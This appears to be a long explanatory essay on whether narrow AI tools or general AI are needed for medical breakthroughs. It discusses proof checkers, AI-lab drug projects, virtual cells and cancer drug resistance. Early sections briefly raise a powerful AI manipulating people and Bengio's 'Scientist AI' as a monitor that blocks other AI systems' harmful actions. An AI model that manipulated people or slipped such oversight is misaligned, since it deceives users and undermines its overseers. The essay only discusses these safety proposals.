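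The fact that people can't do something today doesn't mean that only a dangerous AI could help them do it. Before 2020, nobody could reliably predict the shapes of most proteins, and a system with no power over anyone changed that. Yudkowsky's reasoning applies better to conflicts, where opponents can get the same tools and fight back, than to developing medicines, which doesn't require overpowering a rival. So he may be right about pivotal acts even if narrow tools can cure many diseases. But a country that builds only narrow tools is still exposed to whatever other countries build.

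### Two proposals for stopping short

To address that exposure, Aguirre asks governments to stop everyone from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre wants limits on computing power to keep companies from reaching it. Systems with only one of these properties would be allowed, and systems with two would need careful management.

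In *Keep the Future Human* he explains that he expects people to lose so little because physics and medicine already have human researchers, who need better instruments rather than a data centre full of digital geniuses. If some benefit does require AGI, he argues, humanity can wait until someone can build it safely, whereas a disaster can't be undone. This is a good argument for people who can wait, but the loss is just as permanent for a patient who will die before the slower cure arrives.

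However, Aguirre also proposes joining AI components and ordinary software into larger systems that people can follow and supervise. No component would come close to AGI, but he says the whole would be highly general and capable. He thus accepts that hard problems need general ability and tries to make it safe through the way the parts fit together.

Wherever a system acts without people, he requires guaranteed limits, meaning a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it. A mathematical proof would be the best reason. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, such as that a person can always switch the program off. Proving that a research plan has no harmful consequences will be much harder, because the proof would have to cover the world as well as the program.

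Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, proposed a different restriction with several colleagues in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would have broad knowledge but no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data and estimate how probable each theory is. A second part would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. The system could help human scientists. It could also check other AI systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high.

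This design could meet the need for a system that connects different fields, since the same model would cover bacteria, stomachs and antibiotics. It also addresses Yudkowsky's worry about manipulation, because its designers would train it to give accurate probabilities regardless of how its answers affect people. But someone could ask it which experiment is most likely to lead to a cure, run that experiment, enter the result and ask again. The system would then form an agent together with the person or short program that keeps asking the questions. Bengio's proposal therefore depends on who controls access to the system as well as on its design. The proposal limits what the system pursues but not what it knows, so it is not a proposal for narrow AI.

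### When a general model calls narrow tools

In practice, a language model increasingly does what the chief scientist does in these proposals, and calls narrow programs when it needs them. Aguirre thinks current general models are already reasonably good at "running the show", in the sense of understanding a task and what it would take, while many of the most capable systems at particular tasks are much narrower. To find out which part deserves the credit for a result, researchers can swap the parts and compare. Suppose they tried this on 100 drug projects and counted how many found a promising compound (the numbers are invented):

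| Who directs the project | Without a structure predictor | With a structure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 10 | 40 |
| Language model | 8 | 38 |

Here the narrow tool supplies the new ability, because it adds 30 successes whether the chemist or the language model directs the work. The language model does about as well as the chemist, so it saves labour without finding more compounds. If the last figure were 70 instead of 38, the language model would be using the predictor in ways that the chemist doesn't, and the extra successes would depend on both. A successful demonstration fills in only one of the four cells, so it can't show which part supplies the new ability.

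A narrow tool can also be valuable for checking answers that it did not find. When a general model writes a formal proof, a proof checker can verify it, so people can trust a proof that is far too long for anyone to read. In drug discovery, no program can check a proposed cure in that way, so it is harder to show that a general model's proposals are right.

General models may also start building their own narrow tools, as Drexler's service-developing service would. A language model that needed a protein structure predictor could write the program, train it and test it against known proteins. But it would still need the measured structures for training, and laboratories took almost 50 years to collect those.

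## What experiments supply that reasoning cannot

Laboratories took decades to collect the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. A more intelligent system might have needed fewer. But when several explanations fit everything known, someone has to make new observations to choose between them, and information theory provides a way to calculate the minimum number required.

### Counting the necessary tests

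Suppose a strain of bacteria survives an antibiotic, and a biologist can list a million equally likely combinations of mutations that might explain it. The best yes/no test she can run splits the list in half. Twenty such tests leave only one explanation, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Each test gives her one bit of information, and she needs log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits, to identify the explanation.

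Real tests are sometimes wrong. If a test gives the right answer with probability p, one run supplies at most

bits per run = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With p = 0.9, this comes to 0.53 bits. Dividing 19.9 by 0.53 gives 37.5, so she needs at least 38 runs to be practically certain, no matter how well she chooses them. The number of runs needed rises steeply as the test gets less reliable.

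| How often the test is right | Most bits per run | Fewest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 20 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 38 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 106 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 687 |

Reasoning can help her choose tests that bring her much closer to these minimums. If she tests one explanation at a time, even a perfect test nearly always comes back negative and supplies about 0.00002 bits, so she will need half a million tests on average instead of 20. Reasoning can also rule out explanations before she starts testing. If she can work out from what is known about the antibiotic that only 1,000 of the explanations are plausible, she needs 10 bits, or 19 runs of the 90% test. But if two explanations are equally plausible and both fit everything anyone has observed, she can't decide between them by thinking for longer.

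The 38 runs are not a general limit for biology, because many instruments return much more than a yes or no. A sequencing machine can measure the activity of thousands of genes in one sample, which may separate many explanations at once. The calculation also assumes that the right explanation is on the list. Few doctors in the 1970s would have listed bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers, and testing only the other causes would not have led to the cure. Thinking of a new explanation is a contribution of reasoning that counting bits leaves out.

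### Gravity from three frames of video

People disagree about how little data a superintelligence would need. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. Over about six weeks, the flickers form a grid of some four million bits, which turns out to be one frame of a film from another universe. The physicists have a decade to study each frame before the next arrives. They work out most of the other universe's laws from the first three frames, and by the fifth, the new frames look almost exactly as they expect.

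Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. The arithmetic seems to support him, since an uncompressed frame from a basic webcam holds about seven million bits and 20 bits are enough to pick one theory out of a million.

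But nearly all of those bits concern the colour of the apple and the light in the room. The computational physicist titotal replied in 2023 that the film shows apples accelerating downwards but not why. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or apples might carry some unseen property like electric charge. Newton's explanation looks worse than these at first, because it needs an object off screen about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture.

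Two apples falling side by side attract each other with a force of only a few trillionths of a newton. This is too weak to move them visibly closer, so they even look like evidence against Newton. A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two masses in the 1790s, he needed lead balls weighing about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance, and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Choosing between Newton's and Einstein's theories took even finer measurements, such as that of a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. titotal illustrated the argument with a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, then revealed that both were generated by software that contained neither theory.

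Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be among the system's hypotheses. A system could include it without observing anything, because mathematicians had invented the geometry before Einstein needed it. titotal reads him as saying that the system would assign the theory a fairly high probability, which it would need to do before it could build anything with the theory. They agree on the underlying principle. Yudkowsky himself notes that a new bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that it gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

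Einstein's case partly supports both views. He worked out by thinking that nobody in a closed room can tell gravity from the acceleration of a spaceship, and this was one of his starting points. But he also relied on two centuries of measurements, summarised in the laws of Newton and Maxwell. An AI trained on the scientific literature starts with far more than Einstein had, as titotal accepts. It may well find conclusions in published data that everyone else has missed, but it can't work out the result of an experiment nobody has run if the existing data fit more than one outcome.

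### Proofs that a computer can check

No experiment is necessary in mathematics, because the axioms already settle whether a proof is valid. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was posed in 1859. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On 21 November, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*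 (2026).

Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, whose formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. A computer can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs show that calculating the permanent by adding and multiplying takes a number of operations that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with Lean versions.

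An argument of 17 million lines would be hard to trust without such a checker. If each line had a one in a million chance of containing a mistake, the proof would contain 17 mistakes on average, and the chance that it had none would be about 1 in 24 million. With Lean, people only had to confirm that the short statement at the top was the Riemann hypothesis.

A checker also helps a system search for a proof. The system can try a step, learn quickly whether it is valid, and build only on steps that pass. Several copies can work on different parts, since the checker can verify each copy's work. Developers can also use the checker's results as rewards in training, much as AlphaZero learned from the exact outcomes of its games.

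Cell biology has no equivalent, because nobody has a list of axioms for a cell. To find out what a compound does to a cell, someone has to make the compound, add it to living cells and wait, often for days or weeks. The result may vary with the batch of cells or the person handling them. In Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), the economist Mihai Codreanu likewise contrasts a proof, which can be checked against formal rules, with a predicted protein function, which someone has to test in a living system.

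Even in a faster laboratory, a compound that kills diseased cells in a dish would still need to be tested in animals, whereas a proof is finished once it passes the checker. The result in the dish may be accurate without showing whether the compound would help a patient.

### What AI systems have done with laboratories

Several groups have connected AI systems to laboratories, dividing the work between AI and people in different ways. Google's Co-Scientist, first described in 2025, is a set of AI agents that propose hypotheses from the literature, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. In one test, Google's researchers chose to study acute myeloid leukaemia, and the system suggested existing drugs that might treat it. Specialists reviewed the suggestions and selected some to test in the laboratory. Several of these drugs inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish at concentrations that patients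 could plausibly tolerate.

In another test, Co-Scientist generated hypotheses about how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. Within two days, its leading hypothesis was that the DNA acquires tails from various viruses that infect bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had already established this through years of experiments but had not yet published it. The experiments therefore confirmed the hypothesis independently, which is rare in this field, although the system had access to an earlier paper by the same team that contained an important part of the answer. José Penadés, who led the work, said that all the parts of the answer had been published separately and that the system had put them together.

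Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which retells a feature in *Nature*, describes a case that shows more clearly how much an expert still has to contribute. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Co-Scientist how to attack MYC, a protein that escapes normal control in most cancers. Overnight it read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one. The remaining strategy reversed her laboratory's idea of dissolving the clusters of proteins that switch on the MYC gene, and proposed sticking them together until the DNA became unreadable.

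But Pertl and a colleague had first spent nearly an hour correcting the system's understanding of the question. It had mistaken the target, the clusters, for the drug. It had also assumed that the clusters always switch genes on, when some switch them off. Weeks later she ran the request again, limited to the deadlines and budget of a doctorate, and the system returned no viable hypothesis. The first run shows that the system can produce an idea that specialists find new, and the second shows that producing the idea was not the main obstacle.

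Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, handles more of the cycle. People chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. It suggested a way to measure this in cultured cells and a list of drugs to try. Scientists ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the results and suggested further drugs and a follow-up test of gene activity. The best candidate was ripasudil, an eye drop already used for glaucoma in Japan, which made the cells take up more material.

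The experiments did not test whether ripasudil preserves anyone's sight. The idea was also less new than it first appeared, because researchers had already discussed drugs of the same class for macular degeneration. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, notes that Robin and Co-Scientist both did in hours what would take a research team weeks or months of reading, refining hypotheses and interpreting data. That saves a lot of time, but growing the cells took as long as before.

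C2S-Scale, a 27-billion-parameter model that Google and Yale University released in October 2025, used measurements of cells as well as text to predict how a drug would affect tumour cells. It represents each cell as a list of genes, ordered by how active they are. The researchers wanted a drug that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. C2S-Scale simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs with and without the signal and selected silmitasertib. The team then tested silmitasertib on a type of human cell that had not appeared in the training data. The drug had no effect alone, but with a low dose of the signalling molecule interferon it increased the markers that make cells visible to the immune system by about 50%.

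This was a good test of the model because the prediction was specific and could easily have failed. But it was a single prediction, tested in cultured cells by the team that built the model. The test did not measure whether the combination shrinks tumours in people.

OpenAI's experiment with Ginkgo Bioworks, published in early 2026, came closest to the fast feedback loops of mathematics. The task was to make a protein more cheaply by mixing machinery extracted from cells with nutrients and other chemicals. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the mixtures, and robots in Ginkgo's automated laboratory prepared and measured them, while people loaded supplies and looked after the protocols. Over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and reduced the cost to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous best of $698.

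The protein glows, so an instrument can use its brightness to measure how much has formed. This made each measurement quick, inexpensive and directly relevant to the goal. GPT-5 could try thousands of mixtures at a time without having to explain why any of them worked. Few questions in medicine can be tested this way, and a mixture that suits one glowing protein may not suit another.

### The strongest results of 2026

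By October 2026, AI systems were contributing to drug projects at several companies. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations. One of them, Divergence Labs, is working on food allergies, which are triggered by a molecule called IgE. Standard drugs neutralise the IgE circulating in the blood, but the company wants to remove it from immune cells as well. According to Inc. Russia, Claude turned the company's goals into a detailed plan and then, mostly unaided, produced about 35,000 antibody designs in a month.

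The Tribune's *Anthropic uses Claude to generate 35,000 antibody designs for food allergy treatment* reports that, in the laboratory, Divergence found only three designs that bind to IgE and 20 that dislodge it from cells. Three of those 20 seemed to dislodge it better than the standard drug. No design does both yet, and the next step is to combine the two functions.

At Generate Biomedicines, six employees used Claude to shorten the genetic instructions for CAR-T therapy, which reprogrammes a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. One version was about 70% shorter than the standard one. In laboratory tests, cells carrying it made roughly ten times as many receptors, killed tumour cells more efficiently and stayed active for longer. At BigHat Biosciences, Claude suggested changes to two antibody fragments, and the company's automated laboratory made and tested about 1,010 variants in ten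 weeks. Several bound to their target more than ten times as tightly as the originals.

The founder and only employee of Mithril Medicine, which works on two rare forms of muscular dystrophy, used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories and got from an idea to encouraging results in mice in under 18 months. He now works at Anthropic. Even if the results hold up, human trials can't begin before late 2028, so getting from mice to human trials will take longer than getting from the idea to the mouse results.

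These advances are useful even though they aren't cures. But none of the reported results shows what the same companies would have achieved in the same time with their own scientists and older software, and a company describing its own product has an incentive to choose its best examples. Anthropic also cautions that most of the work is preclinical, meaning that nobody has yet tried the medicines in people.

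The clearest time savings came from paperwork. At Enveda, Claude checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents, found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and flagged seven more. It cut the reviewers' time from more than 25 hours to under three. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents and 1% in the wet lab, where people handle cells and chemicals.

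### Whether simulation can replace experiment

One way around slow experiments is to run them on a computer. Engineers already test wings in simulation before they build them, because they know the equations for airflow and have checked the results against real wings for decades. A virtual cell would let biologists do the same by predicting how a cell responds when they switch off a gene or add a drug.

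Since nobody can write down the equations for a whole cell, developers train these models on measurements. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested the models on data from an experiment in which biologists had boosted the activity of 100 individual genes and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The researchers trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then used them to predict the effects of the other pairs.

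The researchers compared seven deep-learning models with simple addition. If boosting gene A raises the activity of a third gene by two units and boosting gene B raises it by three, addition predicts that boosting both will raise it by five. All seven models made larger errors than addition did. A virtual cell is worth having for the cases in which two genes interact. Addition can't predict those cases, but the models predicted them poorly too.

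Models with more data may do better. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported in 2025 that its State model beat simple baselines at predicting the effects of deliberate changes to cells. The model was trained partly on data from more than 100 million cells altered in this way. Further progress will probably depend on measurements at least as much as on cleverer programs. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, or roughly 200 million pairs of genes. Testing each pair in 100 cells would take 20 billion cells, and would cover only one cell type at one moment, without drugs.

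Biologists are now planning on roughly that scale. In October 2026 the nonprofit Biohub, the US Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and several companies announced a $1.8 billion programme to collect open data for such models. In CNA's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*, Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, says that current datasets contain hundreds of millions of cells, while an accurate model will need billions and eventually trillions. He expects a first dataset in about a year and accurate models within five years, whereas this work would normally take decades.

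The headline figure somewhat overstates the new money. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) gives the main parts as follows:

- Biohub's own $500 million, which it had already announced in April. Of this, $400 million is for new measuring technology and $100 million for research elsewhere.
- More than $500 million over five years from the Department of Energy, for measurement, modelling and computing.
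- Datasets and repositories from the NIH, built with more than $500 million of earlier federal funding.
- $300 million from Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta together.

Therefore, only about $800 million of the total was a new commitment. The companies will also have access to the data they pay for before the public does.

The programme's plan to measure many more cell types and conditions matters more than the number of cells, because a million cells from the same dish, given the same drug, mostly repeat one another. A trillion cells may therefore provide fewer than a trillion useful observations. Even with more variety, a model trained on cells in dishes may not predict what happens in a body, where cells of many kinds affect one another for years.

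A virtual cell could be very valuable without replacing experiments. Suppose 10 of 4,000 drugs have the effect a laboratory wants. If the laboratory tests drugs at random, it will find one that works for every 400 it tries, on average. If a model's picks are ten times as likely to work, that falls to 40, even though most of the picks are still wrong. C2S-Scale gave this kind of help. The laboratory still has to run the 40 tests, because the model's predictions don't show which of its picks are wrong.

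A system can also sometimes do without good predictions if it can measure and react quickly. In a discussion among readers of Understanding AI, one argued that no AI could predict chaotic systems such as the weather much further ahead than people can. Another replied by citing Gwern's remark that fast control can make up for poor prediction, as it does when engineers contain the unstable plasma in a fusion reactor. An insulin pump that continually reads a patient's blood sugar works similarly. But this approach depends on constant observation, so it doesn't help when a disease takes months to show a response to treatment.

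### More hypotheses than anyone can test

If AI makes hypotheses easier to produce but doesn't speed up experiments, untested ideas should pile up. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this in a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

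The scientists also said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but 89% of those who saved any time spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that the share was highest in health and the life sciences. Checking a prediction in these fields often means testing it in a wet lab, so the time spent on checking and the wait for experiments are partly the same problem.

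These are the impressions of people recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The researchers also didn't ask how good the untested hypotheses were. Still, the growing backlogs would be hard to explain if experiments had sped up as much as everything else. Not everyone's backlog grew, and 25% reported that theirs shrank. Scientists who work entirely on computers can often test an idea without leaving their desks.

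A longer list of ideas helps only if it leads to better choices about what to test. Imagine a laboratory that can test 50 hypotheses a year, 5% of which are right. It makes two or three discoveries a year whether it has 100 ideas waiting or 10,000. If AI helps it raise the share that are right to 20%, it makes ten. Codreanu told Gamble that he is optimistic about AI ranking hypotheses by feasibility, novelty and expected value, though someone must still decide how to weigh an easy test of a small idea against an expensive test of a big one. About half of the scientists surveyed said that AI had pushed their own work towards safer projects.

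The other option is to run more experiments. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* argues that AI removes the limit on the number of researchers, because anyone with enough chips can run more AI researchers, and they can pursue many questions in parallel. That seems right for research done on computers, but the extra researchers need extra laboratories for the rest. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Peter Hall that robots can so far automate only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Existing automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

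Cheaper robots, which AI may well help to design, would lower the cost of experiments and allow more of them. They would do less to speed up experiments that take a long time because the biological processes involved are slow. Codreanu expects that clinical testing and repeating experiments will remain necessary even if the models become very good, at least in the short and medium term.

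## Cancer as a test case

Cancer is a hard test for claims about AI and medicine because most cancer drugs fail in clinical trials, and the trials take years. Few people who promise a cure explain what would count as one.

### What would count as a cure

Cancer is well over a hundred diseases in which cells multiply out of control and can spread. They have different causes and respond to different drugs, so a single cure for all of them is unlikely. Doctors can already cure some. In the early 1960s the most common childhood leukaemia killed almost every child who had it, and now about nine in ten survive for at least five years. Doctors achieved this without a superintelligence, mainly by combining and rescheduling existing drugs through decades of trials.

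A patient is cured when no cancer cell survives to grow back. Doctors can't check this directly, so they wait to see whether the cancer returns, often for five years or more. A treatment that keeps a cancer small until the patient dies of something else would be nearly as good, and prevention would be better. In England, girls offered the vaccine against human papillomavirus at 12 or 13 later had 87% less cervical cancer.

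For cancer as a whole, the death rate is probably the most useful measure. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024), who runs Anthropic, suggests that AI could cut both deaths and new cases by 95% or more, though he expects some rare and difficult cancers to remain. He puts the recent fall in death rates at about 2% a year. At that pace, a 95% reduction would take about 148 years. Progress ten times as fast would take about 15 years, and reaching 95% within a decade would require death rates to fall by about 26% every year.

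### How tumours survive treatment

Many cancer drugs shrink tumours dramatically and then stop working. A simplified calculation shows why.

A tumour of a billion cells weighs about a gram. Suppose each cell division has a one in ten million chance of producing a cell that a particular drug can't kill. Growing from one cell to a billion takes about a billion divisions, so:

expected resistance mutations = 1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 100

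Each mutant cell also leaves descendants. If no cells die as the tumour grows, it contains about 2,000 resistant cells on average before the patient takes the first dose. The drug can kill more than 99.999% of the tumour and still fail, because 100 surviving cells need only 23 doublings to become a billion again.

Now suppose the patient takes two drugs at once, and no single mutation protects a cell against both. A doubly resistant cell needs two separate mutations, so the two probabilities multiply:

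expected doubly resistant cells = 1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.00001

That is about one such cell in every 100,000 tumours. Counting descendants raises the expected number to about 0.004 per tumour, still far below one. But a patient whose cancer has spread may have a trillion tumour cells, which weigh about a kilogram. The expected number is then 0.01 without descendants and about 8 with them, so two drugs may not be enough.

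In *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, Bozic and colleagues (2013) reached similar conclusions with a more realistic model. They first studied 20 melanoma patients taking the drug vemurafenib, then applied the model to other patients with advanced pancreatic, colorectal and skin cancers. The model predicted that two drugs would control the disease for a long time in most patients, provided that no single mutation makes the cancer resistant to both, and that patients with a large amount of cancer would need three.

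They also found that giving two drugs together works much better than giving one after the other. If doctors give the second drug only after the first has failed, the tumour has already regrown from cells that resist the first. By the time it reaches a billion cells again, it contains another hundred or more that resist the second.

These predictions are for ideal pairs of drugs, and real pairs often do worse. A combination can fail if a single mutation makes cells resistant to both drugs. A specific change to one letter of DNA happens about once in a billion cell divisions, so a billion-cell tumour will probably contain it. *Combination of Two but Not Three Current Targeted Drugs Can Improve Therapy* describes a model of this problem in chronic myeloid leukaemia. The T315I mutation protected cells against all three of the targeted drugs available at the time. Two of the drugs together could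 deal with most other mutations, so adding the third didn't help. Chemists later designed ponatinib, which works against T315I but can cause dangerous blood clots.

Cells can also survive two drugs without a mutation in either target. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, a guide for clinicians, gives the example of a pump in the cell's membrane that expels both drugs. Some cells change which genes they use, or stop dividing until the treatment ends. *Cancer Evolvability Determines Therapy Outcomes* therefore models resistance as something that cells acquire gradually, and that slows their growth, rather than as the result of a single mutation. In that case, multiplying two small probabilities greatly underestimates the chance of resistance to both drugs.

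Drug combinations are also limited by what patients can tolerate. Two drugs that are bearable separately may be too toxic together, and lower doses leave more cancer cells alive. For many tumours, doctors don't have even one good targeted drug, let alone two that cancer cells become resistant to in different ways. The standard pair for the kind of melanoma that vemurafenib treats blocks two steps in the same chain of signals. In the main trials, only about a fifth of patients were free of progression after five years.

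Some drug combinations work well. The breast cancer drugs trastuzumab and pertuzumab attach to different parts of the same protein, so a cell that evades one doesn't necessarily evade the other.

People have understood the basic principle of combining drugs that tumours must resist in different ways for decades, which counts against the view that only a superintelligence can cure cancer. Designing the second drug is also the kind of well-defined task that suits narrow tools. But no existing tool can predict all the ways a patient's tumour will adapt, or whether the patient will tolerate both drugs, and learning either requires measurements from patients.

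### From target to approval

After laboratory and animal tests, a new cancer drug usually goes through three phases of human trials. In phase 1, researchers look for a safe dose in a small group. In phase 2, they look for signs that the drug works, and in phase 3, they compare it with the standard treatment, often in hundreds of patients.

The figures for human trials below come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, which tracked drugs from 2011 to 2020. The success rates are for cancer drugs, but the durations are averages for all diseases. The durations of the earlier steps come from a 2010 estimate by scientists at Eli Lilly.

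| Step | Average duration | Cancer drugs that pass | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a compound | 4.5 years | – | Design, chemistry and cell tests |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1 year | – | Animals |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 49% | Recruiting patients, raising doses carefully |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 25% | Recruiting patients, watching tumours respond |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 48% | Waiting for relapses and deaths |
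| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 92% | Reading the evidence |

AI is already speeding up the first step and could shorten the last. It can also help companies find suitable patients and write up results. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders say the company's models cut the writing of trial reports "from months to minutes". However, no software can shorten the wait to see whether a tumour will come back.

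The steps add up to 16 years. If AI found a perfect compound instantly, 11.5 years would remain, so the whole process would be about 1.4 times as fast. Other estimates start the count at different points. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, told the Financial Times that developing a drug takes 12 years on average, four of them for discovery. Instant discovery would then leave eight years. As AI speeds up some steps, the ones it can't shorten soon account for nearly all of the time, as in Amdahl's law.

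Instant discovery also wouldn't stop drugs from failing. Multiplying the four success rates gives 5.3%, so companies have to test about 19 cancer drugs in humans for each one that regulators approve. The success rate is lowest in phase 2, when companies find out whether acting on their chosen target helps patients. If AI could double that rate, twice as many of the drugs that enter human trials would be approved. That might be worth more than saving 4.5 years on each drug, but it would require AI to choose better targets and patients, which is harder than designing a molecule that binds to a given protein.

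Companies could instead use faster discovery to test many more drugs at once. But fewer than one in ten American adults with cancer join a treatment trial, so companies would soon be competing for patients.

### The case that intelligence is not the main limit

Javorsky argues in *AI vs Cancer* that technology companies have misunderstood the problem. AI does best, she writes, where the rules are complete, the goal is clear and feedback is instant, and medicine has none of these advantages. Doctors often lack the measurements that a model would need to analyse, and trials can't produce results faster than the disease progresses. She told IEEE Spectrum in *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026) that even a treatment that works is flawed if it may bankrupt the patient.

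Incentives can also keep a good drug from patients. One of her examples is the cancer drug tanespimycin. Its developer stopped work on it because it was hard to make and too little time remained on its patent to justify further spending. An AI that rediscovered the drug would run into the same problem.

She would spend the money differently. The US National Cancer Institute had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2025, which is 1.3% of the $540 billion that she expects private investors to spend on the pursuit of superintelligence in 2026. In her view, existing AI can already help with drug discovery, with predicting toxicity and with running trials more efficiently. She thus supports the view that narrow tools will suffice if people fix the data and institutions around them. (She works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.)

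Some of her evidence only weakly supports her conclusion. She writes that, by some estimates, medical knowledge was doubling every 73 days by 2020 without greatly reducing cancer deaths. But the 73-day figure comes from a 2011 forecast about the volume of information, and more papers don't necessarily mean better understanding. American cancer death rates have also fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke. She writes that drug approvals have been flat for decades, but American regulators approved about 24 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 46 a year from 2015 to 2024.

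Javorsky's most personal example is more convincing. Her father died of oesophageal cancer after being diagnosed in 2011, when the textbook five-year survival rate was 20%. Fourteen years later it was 21.9%. But over roughly the same period, new immunotherapies greatly improved survival for advanced melanoma, which used to kill most patients within a year. Researchers faced the same regulators and much the same incentives for both cancers, so the difference must come largely from the cancers' biology and what researchers understood about it.

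She also argues that the world already has more brilliant scientists than it can employ. If AI only adds more of them, it may indeed change little. But this argument won't persuade someone who expects a superintelligence to have ideas that no human scientist would have.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, agrees with most of Javorsky's essay. In *F Cancer*, he rejects the idea that the right algorithm would solve cancer by itself, but thinks Javorsky underestimates both the importance of better algorithms and how far away they are. He wants AI that can reason about chemistry, physics and biology, and expects current AI to help mostly with everyday tasks such as paperwork and recruiting trial participants.

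Marcus points out that some drugs probably fail because they work only in certain patients, and nobody knows which ones. A standard rule of thumb for the size of a trial shows how much this matters:

patients per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here d is the difference in response rates between the two groups and p is the average of the two rates. Suppose 20% of patients respond to the standard treatment. A new drug raises the rate to 80% in a tenth of patients and leaves it unchanged in the rest, so the overall rate rises to 26%. A trial open to everyone would need about 790 patients per group to detect the difference reliably. If researchers could identify the patients who benefit beforehand, they would need about 11 per group, though they would have to screen roughly 220 people to find enough for both groups.

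A better understanding of biology can therefore make trials much smaller, and smaller trials usually finish sooner, so insufficient intelligence is part of the reason trials are slow. But to learn which patients respond, researchers need detailed measurements from people who have taken the drug, so Javorsky's point about missing data still applies.

### Amodei's case for going faster

Amodei argues from this connection that intelligence can speed up even the slow steps. In the essay, he rejects both the idea that a superintelligence would transform everything at once and the idea that missing data and social obstacles would leave it with little to do. He lists the main obstacles in biology as data, the speed of the physical world and intrinsic complexity, as quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*. Amodei and Javorsky largely agree on the obstacles but disagree about how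 far intelligence can overcome them.

Amodei imagines "powerful AI" that is better than Nobel prizewinners in most fields, runs as millions of copies, and directs laboratory work as well as analysing data. This is a general system, and Amodei predicts it could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

One of the argument's two main parts is that much of biology's progress comes from a small number of new tools and measurements, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists first noticed CRISPR sequences in bacteria in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn the bacterial system into a tool for editing genes. Amodei thinks that someone clever enough to connect existing findings could make many such discoveries, and that AI could make them ten times as fast.

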